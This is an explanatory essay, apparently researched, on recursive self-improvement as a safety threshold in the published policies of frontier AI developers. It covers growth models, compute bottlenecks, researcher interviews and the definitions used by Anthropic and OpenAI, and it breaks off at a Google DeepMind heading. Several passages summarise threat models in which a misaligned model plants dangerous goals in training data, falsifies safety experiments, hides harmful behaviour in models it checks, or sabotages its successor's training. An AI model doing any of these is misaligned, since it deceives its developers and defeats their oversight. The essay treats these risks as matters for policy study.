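# Recursive self-improvement as a safety threshold in frontier AI developer policies

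## What is recursive self-improvement, and why would a developer treat it as a limit?

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems improve how AI systems are made, so that each generation speeds up the next. In full RSI, AI designs, builds and trains its own successors without needing people. Several leading developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, name the automation of AI research as a danger in their frontier safety policies. These policies are published rules on which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it does when it finds them. They typically set thresholds, which are levels of capability or speed of progress that trigger duties once a model or a company reaches them.

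The British statistician I. J. Good developed the idea in two papers long before the companies existed. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he proposed building a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby Newton, educating it, teaching it how it was built, and then asking it to design "a far more economical and larger machine". He expected an "explosive" development in science, far faster than any before it, and guessed that it would come in 1978.

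Three years later, Good (1965) developed the sketch into an argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine would design better machines than people can. Those machines would design better ones again, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good called the ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, quoted the passage in *Technological Singularity* and answered that such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

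Good's argument starts with a machine that already outperforms everyone at everything. It leaves out the earlier period, where today's developers are, in which AI does part of the research and people do the rest. The argument also doesn't require a single program that edits itself, though some writers have used the term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) that way. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, used RSI to mean an AI rewriting the algorithm it runs on. Lermen, in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, objects that people now apply the term whenever AI automates AI research, which has different consequences from an AI rewriting itself.

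*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defends the wider usage, in which the loop can pass through AI agents, people, automated evaluators and hardware, and is recursive because the gains of each round add to the capacity for the next. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) also gives the "self" a purely structural meaning. The wider meaning is the useful one for a developer because a more capable successor raises the same safety questions whether or not the old model modified its own code.

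### One turn of the cycle

To build a model, developers choose ideas, write code, run experiments, train the model and test it. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026), a report on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divides most of this work between two jobs. Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprising results and decide which ideas should get computing power. Research engineers write the code, watch the runs for crashes, fix bugs and assemble data. The company's researchers often start using a new model before the public can, and they begin the next cycle with a better tool than they had for the last one.

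If AI takes over the coding, a change that took an engineer three days might take an hour. The whole cycle speeds up by much less, because the scientist still needs an idea worth coding, the experiment still needs its time on the chips, and somebody still has to read the result. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law: the steps that have not sped up limit the overall pace. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, describes how human code review became a bottleneck as the company's model, Claude, wrote more and more of the code. An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they enter the codebase. Automation tends to spread through the cycle this way, because speeding up one step makes the next slow step the obvious one to automate.

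Developers also use AI to train and test models. According to Toner and colleagues, they use language models on a massive scale to filter training data and grade answers, tasks that once needed human judgement. One company employee at their workshop was using AI to generate around a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have built alone.

When AI does every step in the loop, it can go from a test result to a new idea, write the code and run it without waiting for a person. Anthropic expects that the pace would then depend on computing power and how quickly the systems discover efficiencies, while people would move to oversight and verification.

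In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer (2026) describes trying a toy version. As an ordinary user, he gave an AI system one general request to train the largest language model it could from scratch. It did so, and when he asked for improvements, it tried and evaluated all kinds. The resulting model was poor, as expected with so little computing power. The exercise is decent evidence that one system can carry out the steps in order, but not that it can build something better than itself.

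### Three things with one name

Public debate runs together three arrangements, which differ mainly in who decides.

In AI-assisted research, people choose the problem, plan the work and give AI parts of it, such as writing a function or finding a bug. Toner and colleagues note that some observers consider this no more unusual than the switch from paper to spreadsheets.

In AI-led research under human direction, people set the goal and judge the outcome, and AI does most of the work in between. In an example Anthropic published in April 2026, its researchers gave Claude agents an open safety problem, roughly whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Methods were scored by how much of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best they recovered. Two human researchers recovered about 23% in a week, while the agents, designing every experiment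 themselves, recovered 97%. People still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

AI R&D automation is the share of AI research and engineering that AI does. It can increase substantially through these two arrangements before anyone reaches full RSI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites Anthropic's own figure that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development work as of August 2026. On the scale Anthropic used, AI leads when it completes most of a task from a high-level request while a human supervises, corrects and approves.

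In full RSI, AI also decides what to pursue. Axios reported in *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, put the chance that a model fully trains its successor by the end of 2028 at 60% or more. In *Losing control of AI is actually the plan* (2026), the journalist Kelsey Piper writes that OpenAI and Anthropic intend to get there by having AI do most of the development work, with people eventually reading the results and reports.

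It is unclear exactly what counts as full RSI. When Conitzer joined a working group on the subject in October 2026, at an event held by the safety nonprofit FAR.AI, its members soon found that they had to define it. They could not take for granted, for example, whether it counts if AI does all the work but people still supply the hardware or approve each proposed step. Conitzer doubts that such approval would mean much for long. Judges deciding on bail, he points out, already tend to defer to fairly simple risk-scoring software, and it would be harder to overrule a superhuman system that recommends its own successor. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* sensibly recommends that anyone who speaks of autonomous RSI specify how much people are involved, and where.

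Without that rule, the companies' statements look contradictory. In its June essay, Anthropic used "recursive self-improvement" only for the end point, an AI that develops its successor autonomously, and wrote "We are not there yet". Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, used the term in 2026 for the process already under way, AI's growing part in building the next generation, and wrote that it "is starting to happen across the industry". OpenAI, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*, saw "early signs" of recursive self-improvement in current systems, also referring to the process.

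### Four reasons to stop short of it

Anthropic expects that AI able to build itself could bring enormous good in science and healthcare. But the case for a limit rests on four problems, each of which arises at a different point in the self-improvement cycle.

Progress can outpace testing and oversight when AI speeds up coding and experiments but testing still runs at human speed. A six-week safety test is adequate if a company develops a new model every year, but if it develops one every month, it will have replaced the model before the test is finished. Clymer, Duan and colleagues call this problem "adaptation lag" in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), and apply it to governments as well as companies. When they wrote the paper in April 2025, the American and British AI institutes assessed models only before external release, so a rapid advance inside a company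 could have caught both institutes unprepared.

A second danger is that a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, can shape its successor by generating training data or grading answers. If AI also does the testing, no independent tester is left to catch the misalignment. Clymer and colleagues describe how a model could plant dangerous goals in synthetic training data, falsify the results of a safety experiment, or fail to report harmful behaviour in a model it is supposed to check.

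All of those require a model that sabotages on purpose, but ordinary flaws can also pass from one model to the next. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) distinguishes a correction that lasts for one task from a change that persists into later rounds or alters how the system makes future changes. Through such lasting changes, selection and inheritance can sustain or amplify a fault. Anthropic worries that the rare misalignment in today's models could compound as they build their successors. It also thinks well-aligned models might instead find safety solutions that people have missed, and it lists the question among those it is least certain about. Good noted in 1962 that a selfish machine might not wish to replace itself with a better one, which would limit the process. He then suggested avoiding that limit by letting the machine improve itself instead.

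People can also lose their understanding of the systems they are building as AI does more of the coding and reading of experimental results. Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume of AI output could overwhelm human oversight long before any of it is too difficult for experts to understand. They quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". In leading open-source AI projects, they found that the amount of code had grown while human review comments per line had fallen. Comments are a crude proxy for understanding, and open-source projects are not frontier labs, but the trend is consistent with what employees describe.

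It also weakens the best-known proposal for a limit. In 2024 a group of international scientists called for a red line against any AI system copying or improving itself without explicit human approval and assistance. Bodkin and colleagues point out that approval is meaningless when the people giving it do not understand the change.

The last concern is that one company or state pulls far ahead because each finished model helps build the next. A developer that keeps its best model for internal use speeds up its next cycle, while its rivals gain nothing. Toner and colleagues warn that development could accelerate enormously in secret, with few outward signs until the resulting systems begin to operate in the world. As a remedy, Good proposed a single machine controlled by the United Nations. Theft might close the gap, but it would also put the dangerous capability in more hands. Clymer and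 colleagues note that a thief with self-improving software could build on it without a talented workforce.

Two of these reasons, inherited misalignment and lost understanding, can apply even at an ordinary pace of progress, as soon as AI does most of the work. Two others, outrunning the tests and opening an unbridgeable gap, require progress to accelerate. The experts at the Georgetown workshop disagreed widely about such acceleration, but they broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion is possible and deserves preparation now.

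### The policies, and why this threshold is an odd fit

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and was then called ARC Evals, introduced the idea of a frontier safety policy in 2023. Anthropic (2023) published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September. A week later, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) set out what a good policy should contain: the test results that would indicate further scaling is unsafe, the protections needed now, a procedure for catching warning signs early, a willingness to pause, and a way for outsiders to check that the company keeps its commitments.

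The core of these policies is a conditional promise to stop, or halt commitment. Amodei (2023) explained it as an if-then rule in *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*: if a model shows certain dangerous capabilities, Anthropic will not deploy it or train more powerful ones until certain safeguards are in place. METR hoped this approach would appeal both to people who want a moratorium and to people who think it is too early to worry, since development stops only if the danger shows up. Amodei called the policies a prototype for regulation, and neither he nor METR offered them as a substitute for it. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies, and twelve had done so by the time of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

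The if-then rule suits biological weapons and cyberattacks well. The feared harm comes from a malicious outsider using the model, so a developer can train the model to refuse, monitor its users and guard the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) against theft. In automated AI research, the user is the developer, the use is legitimate, and the company wants the model to be good at it, so refusals don't help. Guarding the weights still does, but the main protection has to be supervision of the company's own work. A model can also reach the threshold without ever being released to customers, which is why Bodkin and colleagues complain that rules tied to public release miss the risk. In 2023, METR named the automation of AI research, alongside the potential for human extinction, as a case in which adequate protections might be so far out of reach that a policy would have to commit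 to an indefinite pause. In its 2025 survey, METR found that only about half of the twelve policies explicitly covered the automation of AI research.

The other difference is that a biological threshold concerns what a model enables someone to do, while an RSI threshold also has to cover how fast capabilities then grow. Clymer and colleagues give one marker for ability and one for speed, and a laboratory could meet the first without ever meeting the second. The ability marker is met when a laboratory would lose more productivity by giving up its AI agents than by laying off half its engineers and researchers. The speed marker is met when agents could improve to catastrophic capabilities quickly, for example within a year, with less than 100 times the computing power of a frontier training run and the help of a handful of people with generic technical skills.

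Speed also depends on a company's chips, its staff and the slowest step of the cycle, so no test of the model alone can measure it. A policy can instead use something easier to observe. But as one AI researcher said in a survey that Bodkin and colleagues cite, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the explosion it is meant to prevent.

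## When does AI help with AI research become self-sustaining?

A threshold is easiest to defend when something in the world changes at that point. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) proposes one such point for AI research. It defines self-sustaining acceleration as the state in which AI can keep speeding up AI progress "without any growth in exogenous inputs", such as human labour or the computing power for training. If a company stopped hiring and buying chips, its progress would still accelerate above this threshold, but the acceleration would fade below it.

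Two forces determine whether AI's help with a company's AI research becomes self-sustaining. Better AI enlarges the research workforce, which speeds up the next improvement. But researchers find the easy improvements first, so each new one takes more work.

### Doublings that shrink or stretch

The standard growth model compares these forces in the simplest case, where AI already does all the research and the stock of chips stays fixed. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) sets out the model and the evidence for it. Its co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark. The model tracks software quality, which is roughly how much AI work a company gets out of each chip. If software quality doubles, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers, so research effort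 doubles.

The outcome then depends on r, the number of doublings in software quality produced by each doubling of cumulative research effort. If r is 1.5, the company must multiply its cumulative effort by 2^(1/1.5), or about 1.59, to double software quality, so each doubling takes 1.59 times as much work as the one before. But the workforce also doubles each time, so each doubling takes only 0.79 times as long. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 2.69 times as much work and, even with the doubled workforce, 1.35 times as long. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

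If the first doubling takes six months, the later ones take this many months:

| r | First | Second | Third | Tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 6 | 4.8 | 3.8 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.7 | 6 | 8.1 | 10.9 | 87 |

The model therefore has a natural dividing line at r = 1, but a company could cross it without anyone noticing. The first two doublings take about 11 months at r = 1.5 and 14 months at r = 0.7, a difference that chance could explain. The tenth doubling alone takes about three weeks at r = 1.5 and more than seven years at r = 0.7.

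At r = 1.5, the model also implies infinitely many doublings within about 29 months, which is impossible. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches computational and physical limits. How much progress is possible before then is uncertain.

Chan and colleagues take empirical estimates of r from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who used historical data on three subfields of AI research. The central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, but in two of the subfields the 90% range extends below 1, in one case to 0.38. Chan and colleagues average the central estimates and assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months. On those assumptions, each doubling takes 76% as long as the last, and after about 17 months AI progress is ten times as fast as today.

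That timetable depends not only on r but also on how much more gets done when researchers are added. The table above assumes that twice as many researchers get twice as much done in a month. The averages behind the 17-month figure imply that they get 2.6 times as much done, which is odd, because the same paper warns that extra researchers duplicate each other's work. If output is instead proportional to the number of researchers and r stays the same, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months. That is still very fast, but the difference of about six months comes from a number that nobody has measured inside a frontier company.

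The historical estimates of r have other weaknesses. They cover years when companies were adding computing power quickly, and some software advances, such as the transformer design behind today's language models, pay off mainly at large scale. The estimates may therefore credit software with gains that depended on more chips, which would make r look too high. They also mostly ignore improvements made after a model's first training stage, which would make r look too low.

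It is also unclear to what extent better software is equivalent to more researchers. If a model costs half as much to run, a company can run twice as many copies for the same money, but extra copies don't help with choosing good experiments if a single copy can't do it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates cheaper copies from more capable ones and treats research tasks as complements, so that each is worth less without the others. In the paper's model, whether r exceeds 1 depends on the weaker of the two kinds of gain.

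Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reviewed earlier estimates of r and found them inconclusive. It still advised preparing for runaway growth in software, which is reasonable because the plausible values of r fall on both sides of the threshold for self-sustaining growth.

### A reproduction number for AI research

Most of the dangers that worry developers begin before AI research is fully automated, so full automation is a late point at which to start looking for a limit. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) presents a model that also covers the period when people still do part of the work. Its central quantity is a "recursive reproduction number", similar to the number epidemiologists use for infections. An epidemic grows when each case causes more than one new case. In Burtsev's model, an improvement in AI grows over successive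 development cycles when it leads to further improvement larger than itself.

To calculate the reproduction number, Burtsev multiplies how much an improvement in AI could raise the productivity of later research by the share of that gain that survives review, testing, training and deployment to reach the next system. Burtsev then divides the result by the rate at which research gets harder as capability rises. Suppose an improvement could make research 10% more productive, 60% of that gain survives, and the same improvement uses up enough easy ideas to lower productivity by 5%. The reproduction number is then 6 divided by 5, or 1.2, which is above 1, so the improvement amplifies itself. If human reviewers become overloaded and only 40% of the gain survives, the number falls to 0.8, even though the model is just as capable.

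This extends the simpler model. Burtsev's number equals r if AI does all the research, none of the gain is lost on the way, and progress is measured in doublings of software quality.

The delay before an improvement leads to better research limits how quickly the amplification can proceed, but doesn't affect whether the reproduction number is above or below 1. An advantage can grow at most by a factor of the reproduction number in each cycle. With a number of 2 and a six-month cycle, it can at most double every six months, however many researchers and chips the company adds. Harder problems can end the amplification altogether. As a research approach nears its limits, the difficulty rises until the number drops below 1, and it stays there unless a new idea makes further improvement possible.

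Burtsev's scenarios show that the reproduction number passing 1 might be a poor guide to how much feedback speeds up AI progress. Without feedback, his model reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning broad competence across a chosen set of tasks, after 24 years. In one scenario, the reproduction number rises only slightly above 1 and falls back before AGI, but AGI still arrives after about 13 years. In another, the number never reaches 1, and feedback still brings AGI forward by 2.7 years. These figures are not forecasts, because nobody has measured the model's inputs and Burtsev chose them to illustrate different kinds of behaviour.

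This makes a safety threshold hard to set. Progress doesn't become self-sustaining at any particular level of model ability, and fast progress isn't evidence that it has, because a company can also go faster by spending more. It can happen with people still in the loop, provided they review and integrate the AI's work efficiently. Even a company that measured its own number correctly could miss the change. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, three developers are each below 1 but learn readily from one another, and the group as a whole rises above 1. The step from AGI to far more capable systems then takes 2.8 years, compared with 6.1 years for closed laboratories that share little.

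### Why the loop might stall

The strongest argument against a runaway loop applies Amdahl's law to computing power. Software can't manufacture chips, so if AI research needs thinking and experiments in fairly fixed proportions, a vast automated workforce would soon be waiting for chips to run its experiments.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines whether thinking and computing power can replace each other in AI research. It estimates the elasticity of substitution, which measures how strongly companies shift from one input to the other when relative prices change. The data are 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If the elasticity is above 1, more thinking can make up for a shortage of computing power. If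 it is below 1, the shortage eventually limits progress, and an intelligence explosion would require ideas to become easier to find as research advances, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

Two versions of the model gave opposite answers. The first used raw computing power and produced an estimated elasticity of 2.58, which makes an explosion possible. The second counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the scale of its largest models. Those models had grown so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even as computing power got cheaper. The estimate fell to −0.10, statistically no different from zero, which would mean that extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments.

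Neither result settles the question. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. In effect, this assumes that the number of large experiments never changed, and they warn that the second estimate "could be badly wrong" as a result. The first estimate uses better data but doesn't account for the possibility that larger models need larger experiments.

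More efficient algorithms don't remove the bottleneck by themselves, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and for full-scale training in the same proportion. Learning more from small experiments could help. If a test at a thousandth of full scale predicts the full-scale result, a company can run a thousand tests in place of one full-scale run. But this is a one-time gain, and progress would keep accelerating only if AI kept getting better at such predictions. Chan and colleagues note that researchers already extrapolate successfully from very small models in some cases, and they leave open how far the method can go.

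Time and data could also slow the loop. A major training run can take three months or more, which sets a minimum for Burtsev's delay unless companies get most of their gains by improving models they have already trained. Chan and colleagues also expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028. In mathematics and coding, companies have partly avoided this limit by having models attempt problems and learn from whether their answers are right. AI research suits that method fairly well, since an agent can change a training procedure and see whether the model improves, but in biology the feedback may have to come from slow and expensive laboratory work.

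### Doubts about the idea itself

Other critics question whether the loop, as usually described, makes sense. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" is, since companies run many copies of a model with the same training. Salvaggio compares a closed loop of such copies to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker, because without varied input the copies converge on the same ideas and amplify noise.

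*From AGI to ASI* interprets "self" in purely structural terms, which answers the question about identity. It also counts division of labour among specialised agents as one of the ways a system can improve, so the participants need not all be alike. The warning about convergence is more serious, but it applies to a loop with no outside signal. When an experiment fails to improve a model, that result is an outside signal, regardless of what the agents that designed the experiment believed.

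Salvaggio has a better argument about judgement. Recent progress, he writes, owes much to training on tasks that a computer can mark right or wrong. Success on such tasks needn't carry over to choosing a research question or recognising a dead end. He is therefore wary of reading too much into METR's estimate, based on benchmarks, that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed. He cites an experiment that gave AI agents research questions from papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine learning conference, but were not yet public. Human researchers graded the results. The agents handled the engineering but responded poorly to feedback and persisted with approaches that had plainly failed.

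Claude agents did far better in Anthropic's weak-supervision experiment, where people had chosen the problem and supplied a score to maximise. The two results suggest that AI can already do excellent research when someone has defined success, but does much worse when it must define success itself. However, AI is starting to handle some parts of judgement. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which AI predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts.

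A researcher named Yang similarly told Der Spiegel (2026) that people still decide which part of the code AI should improve and must check what it writes line by line. The need for human checking was already weakening, as Anthropic's automated reviewer shows. Both barriers count against full RSI in current systems, but they don't show that the loop can never sustain itself. In Burtsev's model, it could sustain itself with people still choosing the goals.

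Some sceptics point to financial motives. Salvaggio notes that Anthropic commissioned METR's report and withheld the most useful evidence from publication, and that the report appeared shortly before the company's stock market debut. 虎嗅网's *递归自我改进（RSI）成为AI新热词* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, argues that warnings about RSI help the leading companies, because only they can afford the safety reviews that such warnings seem to justify. These are good reasons to want independent measurements, but they don't show that the danger is invented. Researchers without a frontier company to promote, including Bengio, also take it seriously.

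### What AI researchers expect

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) is the most detailed account of opinion inside the field. In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 of the 182 researchers they had invited, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven worked at frontier companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and the rest came from nonprofits or elsewhere in industry.

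Only two participants clearly dismissed the premise that AI could improve itself recursively, and 20 named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They agreed much less about explosive growth. Participants raised technical doubts about it in 16 interviews. Eleven participants mentioned computing power as a possible limit, and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished carrying out research from having good ideas, and often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. Two participants said, more specifically, that AI can generate plenty of ideas but someone has to tell the good ones from the bad.

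Employees of frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company researchers said they had seen earlier objections turn out to be wrong. Sceptics replied that companies answer to investors and have reason to exaggerate. But one academic said that talking about such scenarios could get a researcher "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

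The numbers are a poor guide to the whole field's views. Six in seven invitees did not take part, and ten participants came through personal recommendations or a training programme for AI safety researchers, which may have favoured people already worried about the subject. The interviews also predate a year of rapid progress. The participants' reasoning is less outdated than the counts, especially on whether a red line (a limit that triggers a major response from developers or governments) could work.

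Participants in the study disagreed about concrete red lines. A forecasting researcher said they drift away from the danger. This is right because, in the growth models, the outcome depends on the balance between the gains from AI and the rising difficulty of research, and a benchmark score measures at most one of these. Others doubted that anyone could verify compliance or even define self-improvement, since an ordinary program for optimising code might qualify. One participant worried that a line drawn too early would block useful work and one drawn too late would be useless. A former frontier company researcher partly defended red lines, calling them "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy".

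Five participants clearly preferred transparency to fixed limits, often without being asked about it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* makes the idea of transparency more specific by proposing 14 measures, including how researchers divide their time, how a company splits its spending between staff and computing power, and how often AI systems subvert the research they are doing. No single measure would reveal a self-sustaining loop, but changes in several at once would be hard to dismiss as evidence of one.

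### Drawing the line by who does the work

The other way to define a threshold is by how much of the work people still do, rather than by growth rates. The British government's AI Security Institute, in its *Technical primer* of November 2026, reserves the term RSI for cases with no human intervention, and adds that progress could slow down as well as speed up.

Jackson addresses the same problem in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit. She asks how to distinguish routine AI development from true RSI, and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. Examining configurations is promising because the same model poses different risks as a coding assistant and as an agent that can launch training runs. The institute is still working with developers on the guidance. It reports on its *Recursive Self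 Improvement Initiative* page that there is broad agreement that systems capable of RSI need a new kind of oversight, but no consensus on what that should be.

Researchers from Chinese universities and technology companies, including Tsinghua and ByteDance, proposed a finer scale in September 2026 in a paper titled *The Last AI Built by Humans* (CNA, *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*, 2026). People still lead development at the lower levels, and AI takes on more of it at higher levels (Live Science, *Could AI ever build itself?*). 虎嗅网 places most current systems at levels 2 and 3, where AI looks for ways to improve and decides what experience to gather. At level 5, AI can change the improvement mechanism itself.

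That top level closely matches the older concept of strong RSI. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) adopts Roman Yampolskiy's distinction between weak RSI, where a system improves within a fixed method and meets diminishing returns, and strong RSI, where it gets better at improving itself. The paper finds no deployed system that has convincingly reached the strong form.

Scales like these are easier to apply than r, since a company can see who chose an experiment or approved a change. But they don't measure whether progress is accelerating. A level 5 system could rewrite its own improvement process and gain almost nothing, while progress might accelerate at a company with people at every checkpoint. The ratings can also be hard to assign. *ZGCM-1* (2026), which describes an open model for mathematics and search, rates AI's part in building the model on a separate five-level scale.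 The ratings range from level 2 to level 4 depending on the task, and the paper concludes that a single level for the whole process would be misleading.

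## How do the companies' written policies define the threshold?

In their safety policies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind define the threshold both by comparing AI with the people whose work it could do and by looking at how fast AI is improving. The exact wording determines when a company's duties begin, and it changes often. Anthropic first added a threshold for AI research in October 2024 and had revised the wording four times by July 2026.

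### Anthropic: from one junior researcher to the whole staff

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, had a threshold for models that could survive and copy themselves without human help, but none for models that could do AI research. The company changed this a year later for two reasons, according to the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Self-copying, at the levels it had first considered, did not seem to need stronger safeguards, and AI that significantly advanced AI development could bring progress too rapid and unpredictable for the company to evaluate in time.

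In March 2025 Anthropic split the new threshold into two levels, and it kept both in version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025. A model would reach the lower level, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The higher level, AI R&D-5, required a dramatic acceleration in effective scaling, which combines growth in computing power with growth in the efficiency of algorithms. Anthropic would count one year's growth as dramatic if it equalled two years' growth at the average pace of 2018 to 2024. It estimated that pace at about 35-fold a year, which put the threshold at roughly 1,000-fold growth in one year.

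The lower level, AI R&D-4, soon became hard to apply. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross it, but added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that doing so required more subjective judgement than it liked. Two weeks later it replaced the policy with version 3.0, which dropped the entry-level threshold.

The timing looks bad because Anthropic removed the lower threshold, AI R&D-4, just as its models were approaching it. The removal is partly defensible because the new policy has a separate threshold for models with enough access and enough skill at subterfuge to sabotage high-stakes work. Anthropic expects this threshold to apply first to models used inside AI companies, which could manipulate how their successors are trained. AI R&D-4 had required Anthropic to make a case about much the same danger.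 But the new policy has no threshold for an early stage of research automation, and Anthropic concedes in it that adding thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure may be sensible.

Version 3.0 still defined the threshold as doubled speed, meaning AI that could "compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into a single year". Some readers wondered whether this meant doubling progress in AI capabilities or doubling each researcher's output. In version 3.1, on 2 April 2026, Anthropic chose progress in capabilities. This test is harder to meet because researchers who work twice as fast may still have to wait for chips.

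Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 8 July 2026. A model can now cross the threshold either by being able to replace people or by speeding up progress. To cross it by replacement, the model must be able to substitute fully for all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which the company defines as within a factor of five.

The speed route has more conditions. It applies only if Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as it would expect without significant help from AI. The pace must also be double the fastest it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. It must be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or chips, explains a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

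Because growth compounds, doubling the rate means fitting two years of growth into one, which squares the annual growth factor. In the policy's illustrative example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in an ordinary year, so the effective scale of training grows ninefold. Doubling that rate would mean 81-fold growth in a year. With the 35-fold baseline from 2025, it would mean more than 1,000-fold growth. The threshold therefore depends heavily on the baseline, and the July text doesn't give an official number for it.

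The July revision also settled how to treat cases where AI contributes a great deal but overall progress is no faster. Suppose capabilities used to grow ninefold a year, and harder problems would now reduce that to threefold without AI. If AI brings growth back to ninefold, it has doubled the exponential growth rate compared with a world without it, but the overall trend hasn't changed. Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold, because the trend might continue without accelerating.

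The threshold is sensible for detecting runaway growth but poor for detecting inherited misalignment or lost understanding, which don't depend on speed. A company that still needed some of its researchers could come to depend on AI for half its progress without meeting either the speed test or the replacement test. Anthropic intends the threshold to capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement" and admits that it has been difficult to make measurable.

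Anthropic's policy applies the threshold to research in any field where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power, including energy, robotics and weapons as well as AI. For now, the company evaluates its models only on AI research, where it thinks they are strongest and easiest to assess.

### OpenAI's "High" and "Critical"

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, made self-improvement a category of its own. OpenAI had previously treated it as part of a broader category called Model Autonomy, but separated it because a rapid, hard-to-track rise in capabilities seemed a distinct danger that needed its own tests.

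A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level when its impact is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what they could do in 2024. Fixing the year is a good feature because researchers get used to working with AI every day, and the threshold would keep rising if OpenAI compared each new model with the previous year's working habits.

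OpenAI's framework defines "Critical" as the level at which a model can improve itself recursively, which OpenAI equates with fully automated AI research and development. Either of two indicators is enough to meet this threshold. The leading indicator is "a superhuman research-scientist agent". The lagging indicator is a generational improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, at a pace the company can sustain for several months.

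Neither indicator for OpenAI's "Critical" threshold requires full automation. A superhuman AI scientist might still depend on human engineers, and a company might progress five times as fast with people approving every important step. The threshold therefore covers more than full recursive self-improvement, which makes it more cautious than OpenAI's description suggests.

OpenAI's thresholds don't match its research goals very well. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI said in September 2026 it had built an "automated research intern" that could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. By March 2028, the company aims to have an automated AI researcher that would set its own research questions and need less supervision. An intern sounds more junior than the mid-career engineer in the "High" threshold, but OpenAI defines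 the intern by the tasks it can do and "High" by the effect on every researcher's work, so achieving one is little evidence of achieving the other. An automated researcher could also choose its own questions without being superhuman, so OpenAI could reach its 2028 goal and still not meet the leading indicator for "Critical".

The framework's wording may soon change. In May, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach in a separate document on its legal obligations. By August, after a security incident involving its own models, the company had promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to "evolve" the framework.

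### Google DeepMind and other developers

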